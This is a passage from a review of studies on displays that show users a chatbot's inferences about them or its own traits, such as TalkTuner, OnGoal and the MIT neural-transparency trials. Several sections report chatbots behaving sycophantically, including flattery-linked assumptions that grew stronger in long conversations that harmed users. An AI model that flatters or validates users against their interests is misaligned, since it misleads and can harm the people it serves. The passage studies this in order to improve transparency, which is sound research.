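*OnGoal* (2025) adds a summary of the user's goals to a chat. A language model lists the goals it finds in the user's messages and judges whether each reply confirms, contradicts or ignores them. Users can open an explanation of each judgement. In a study, 20 people used a chatbot to write an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting goals, such as formal versus informal language. Everyone could see the six goals, but only half saw the judgements.

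People who saw the judgements reported less mental effort and rated the replies higher for meeting their goals (4.5 versus 4.1 out of 5). But OnGoal's own judgements provided no evidence that those replies met more goals (3.7 versus 3.8 on average). Some people changed a "no" to a "yes" after reading an explanation. They may have noticed something they had missed or deferred to the tool. People rated its judgements of the replies as much less accurate than its lists of inferred goals (2.9 versus 4.1 out of 5), so they didn't accept everything it showed them.

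### TalkTuner

TalkTuner, a dashboard that Chen and colleagues built in 2024, shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them while they talk to it. According to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), the idea came when Fernanda Viégas, one of the project's leaders, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress.

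The dashboard uses the probes described earlier, which Chen and colleagues trained on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model.

| Attribute | Possible values | Probe accuracy on test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% |
| Gender | Male, female | 94% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 97% |

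Each attribute starts as "unknown". As the conversation continues, the dashboard shows the most likely value and a confidence percentage. Users can click an arrow to set a value to 100% or 0%. TalkTuner then shifts the chatbot's activations to match, and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. Participants asked for advice on a birthday party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat for one task, the dashboard without controls for another, and the full dashboard for the third.

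After six turns, the dashboard was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, less often than on the artificial test conversations. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. These figures compare the inferences with the actual person, so they don't show how accurately the probes measure the chatbot's belief. One man kept receiving suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed that the chatbot took him for a woman. The researchers saw several such cases, in which the inference was wrong about the user but correctly explained the chatbot's behaviour.

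Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that it was so accurate. Nearly half used the controls to uncover biased answers. When one participant set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's model of them (6.1 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.0), though seven worried about privacy and five said seeing the inferences was uncomfortable.

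The study shows that people can use such a display to find out why a chatbot treats them the way it does. But it can't show how much the display reduced the estimation gap, because participants didn't guess the chatbot's inferences before seeing them.

TalkTuner also displays demographics instead of goals. The travel user could correct their age and income and still get the layover, because the dashboard has no setting for speed. One woman had to set her gender to male to get better answers, which gave the chatbot a false belief about her. If the display had included an entry such as "wants detailed answers", she could have changed that instead.

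### From demographics to goals

Researchers and others discussed TalkTuner at a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Weaver reports that participants worried about probes that reflect stereotypes and displays that oversimplify. Their proposals included studying real conversations, giving users access to the traits inferred about them, and creating incentives for companies to open up their models.

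The probes that Cheng and colleagues trained in 2026 are closer to what a display of goals would need, since they estimate whether a model assumes that a user wants reassurance, information or practical help. In the larger of two Llama models, the probes explained an average of 64% of the variation in the assumption scores, and 91% for emotional support. Cheng and colleagues suggest a dashboard that shows these assumptions and lets users override them, but they say that how people would react to it remains an open question.

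Such a display would probably have to keep updating. Cheng and colleagues also had three models state their assumptions about the users in eight very long transcripts from people seriously harmed by their conversations with chatbots. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the assumptions the researchers linked to flattery, such as that the user wanted emotional support, grew stronger as the conversations went on. A summary from the first few messages would have missed this. Llama-70B did not show the same rise.

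### Displays of a chatbot's traits

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have run two trials of *neural transparency*, their term for showing users a reading of a model's internal activations. The displays showed traits of the chatbot, such as empathy and sycophancy, rather than its beliefs about the user. The trials are still relevant because they compared people's estimates with a readout.

In the first trial, described earlier, Karny and colleagues could analyse 15 traits, and the 80 participants misjudged 11 of them in the chatbots they had designed. They overestimated attractive traits such as honesty and underestimated sycophancy. But their predictions were positively correlated with the readout for all 15 traits, including empathy (r = 0.68). Participants therefore had some insight into how the chatbots differed, even though they were often wrong about the level of a trait.

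About half of the participants then saw a circular chart of their chatbot's traits. They rated the chart very helpful (6.0 out of 7) and trusted their chatbot more than the other participants did (5.6 versus 5.1). But they did not revise their instructions more often, design chatbots with different traits, or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. Everyone had predicted their chatbot's traits before the chart appeared, so the trial couldn't show whether the chart made those predictions more accurate.

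In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested displays of a chatbot's traits with 246 people. Participants read the chatbot's instructions, predicted six of its traits, chatted with it for ten minutes, and then rated the traits they had observed. They did this twice, with a conventional assistant and a role-playing character. Nobody saw a display in the first session. In the second, one group saw only a list of the traits with definitions, another saw a chart calculated from the instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message, with a history and alerts about large changes.

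The researchers measured each person's error as

RMSE = √( ⅙ Σ (rating − score)² ),

where the sum covers the six traits, and both ratings and scores run from −1 to 1. In the first session, errors averaged 0.57 for predictions about the assistant and 0.63 for predictions about the character. Talking to the chatbot didn't help. When the researchers scored both sets of ratings against the same starting readout, the errors rose to 0.63 and 0.71. To put such figures in context, researchers could calculate the error of someone who rated every trait as 0.

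In the second session, participants with either chart made better predictions than those with only the list (by 0.49 standard deviations) and rated the chatbot's average behaviour more accurately afterwards (by 0.36). The changing chart improved those later ratings more than the fixed one did. The predictions partly measured how well participants could read the chart, because they could look at it while predicting. The later ratings are stronger evidence, because participants had to combine what they had seen over a whole conversation.

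People who saw only the list became 0.41 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, that they could predict a chatbot's behaviour, but they did not become more accurate. People who saw a chart did not become more confident.

These are all errors only if the readout is correct. One participant ignored the changing chart, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, although its average score on the readout was −0.38. The replies seemed kind. The readout may have detected something that wasn't apparent in the text, or it may have been wrong about that conversation. The researchers had validated it mainly on instructions and messages written by another language model, so this case doesn't show whether the participant or the readout was right.

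### Fitting people's feedback to the learner

Another approach is to change how people give feedback so that it fits the system's assumptions about what feedback means. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with people who compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

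A system that learns from such comparisons needs to assume why people prefer one clip to another. It might assume that they count the points scored within each clip (its *partial return*), or that they judge how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available (its *regret*). Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. In one clip, it makes two moves away from the destination and collects a coin, which scores −1 in total. In the other, it makes two moves towards the destination, which scores −2. The first clip has the better partial return, but it leaves the vehicle seven moves away, so the final total can be at most −1 + 43 = 42. The second can still lead to −2 + 47 = 45, so it is better by 3 points when judged by regret. If a person chooses the second clip for that reason and the system assumes they counted points, the system will misjudge what they value.

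The researchers tried showing people the relevant number for each clip, training them to use it, and changing the question.

| Change | People per group | Did answers fit partial return better? | Did answers fit regret better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

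The new questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Another wording, tested in a game with random events, moved answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers had intended a different effect. A better fit usually helped the system learn what the game rewarded, but the system learned less well from people trained to count points in the same game.

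Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these methods change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is plausible, and there is nothing sinister about teaching people to express their goals differently. But the experiments can't test this claim, because the researchers told participants what to value. A person choosing between real flights might come to care about whatever number appears beside each one.

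Displaying the number also requires already knowing the user's goals, so the researchers treat it as a proof of concept. If the travel assistant used its own belief about those goals instead, it would rate the layover at 0.64 and the direct flight at 0.49. A user who trusted those scores would choose the layover, and the assistant would take the choice as further evidence that they wanted a bargain.

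Instead of training people, designers can choose an assumption that already fits how people answer. In the experiment with a different game, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return. Training makes most sense when no learning method can handle the way people naturally answer. Even then, it addresses how the system interprets feedback, and users still have to guess what the system currently believes.

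### How a display can mislead

A summary may not match what drives the system's behaviour. OnGoal's judgements, for example, came from a separate process, not the model that wrote the replies. Even a model's own statements can be unreliable. In Cheng and colleagues' work, the more a model assumed that a user wanted emotional support, the more validating its reply tended to be (an average correlation of 0.62). *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the test with an original model and four variants. The correlation was between 0.15 and 0.35 in four of the five, but −0.02 in the fifth. Users of the fifth model could not have used a display of that assumption to predict how validating its replies would be.

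Controls can have misleading labels too. When Cheng and colleagues strengthened a model's assumption that the user wanted objectivity, its replies became vaguer and more hedged. They had expected the replies to become less sycophantic. A user who moved a slider marked "wants objectivity" to get a straight answer could get a vaguer one.

A display that was accurate at first can also go out of date. One participant in the larger MIT trial relied on the fixed chart and rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, close to their original prediction, although the readout had shown strong honesty in 10 of the 13 turns.

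An accurate display can still give users false reassurance. The clarifying questions in *Is That Clear?* led to responses that followed people's preferences, but people checked those responses less. The smaller MIT trial found that its chart increased trust, but found no sign that people designed better chatbots. Designers who measured only satisfaction or trust would have considered both a success.

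More detail can also overload people. Karny and colleagues limited their second display to six traits to avoid this, but participants still found the changing chart less clear than the fixed one. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study, people who learned to calculate regret and then learned a new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points. A travel assistant could reduce the burden by showing only the one or two beliefs that affect the current choice.

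Finally, users may adopt the displayed goal as their own. Suppose the travel user sees the assistant's belief that cost matters most to them and moves halfway towards it, to weights of 0.35 on time, 0.35 on cost, 0.20 on comfort and 0.10 on privacy. The distance between their stated goals and the assistant's belief falls from 0.30 to 0.15, even though the assistant's belief hasn't changed. Some people may change their stated goals because they have discovered what they really want, and others because the display persuaded them. Recording people's goals beforehand would show that they changed, but not which of these was the reason.

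### A trial that separates estimate, feedback and error

A trial of the travel assistant could test a restatement as follows.

1. Before participants see the assistant, they choose between pairs of flights for a trip they might really take. The researchers estimate each person's weights, θ, from these choices.
2. In each round, the researchers give the assistant a known belief, m. It is right in a third of the rounds, wrong about time and cost in another third, and wrong about comfort and privacy in the rest. The assistant proposes the flight that is best under that belief.
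3. One group reads a restatement, such as "I think price matters most to you on this trip, more than twice as much as speed. I also think comfort matters slightly more than speed."
4. The control group reads an equally long text that contains nothing about the belief, such as "I compare fares from several airlines before making a suggestion. Timetables change often, so I check each flight again before I show it to you."
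5. In a random half of the rounds, participants estimate the assistant's weights with sliders and say how confident they are. The other rounds show whether being asked changes their feedback.
6. Participants accept the proposal or respond in their own words. The assistant updates its belief by a fixed rule, and the researchers record the new belief.
7. At the end, participants choose between flights again, without any text, to show whether their goals have changed.

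The control text matters because reading anything takes time and may make people think harder about a proposal. Adding a group with no text would measure that effect.

The researchers can score the estimate by its distance from m, and compare it with what a person would get by repeating their own goals. To score the feedback, they can have raters who don't know which text a participant saw convert each response into a requested change in weights, c. The share of the needed change that the user requested is then

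c · (θ − m) / ‖θ − m‖²,

where the dot means multiplying the two sets of changes goal by goal and adding the results, and the denominator is the sum of the squared differences between θ and m. A score of 1 means the user asked for enough change overall, and a negative score means they pushed the assistant the wrong way. The travel user's correction scores about 0.18, the same as their w. When the assistant is already right, the formula doesn't apply, and the researchers should count needless corrections instead. System error is the distance between the assistant's new belief and the goals recorded at the start.

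Keeping the three scores separate shows where a display succeeds or fails.

| Estimate | Feedback | System error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Lower | Users understood the belief and corrected it |
| Better | No better | No lower | Users saw the mistake but couldn't or didn't correct it |
| Better | Better | No lower | The assistant misinterpreted the corrections |
| No better | Better | Lower | The text prompted useful feedback without improving users' estimates |

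If the effect were 0.36 standard deviations, as in the larger MIT trial, a study would need about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller groups might be enough if each person completed many rounds.

A few extra rounds could test for false reassurance. The assistant would hold the right belief and restate it correctly, but then propose a flight that didn't fit it. If people who read the restatement accepted more of these flights than the control group did, the restatement, though accurate, would have made them worse at noticing a bad booking.
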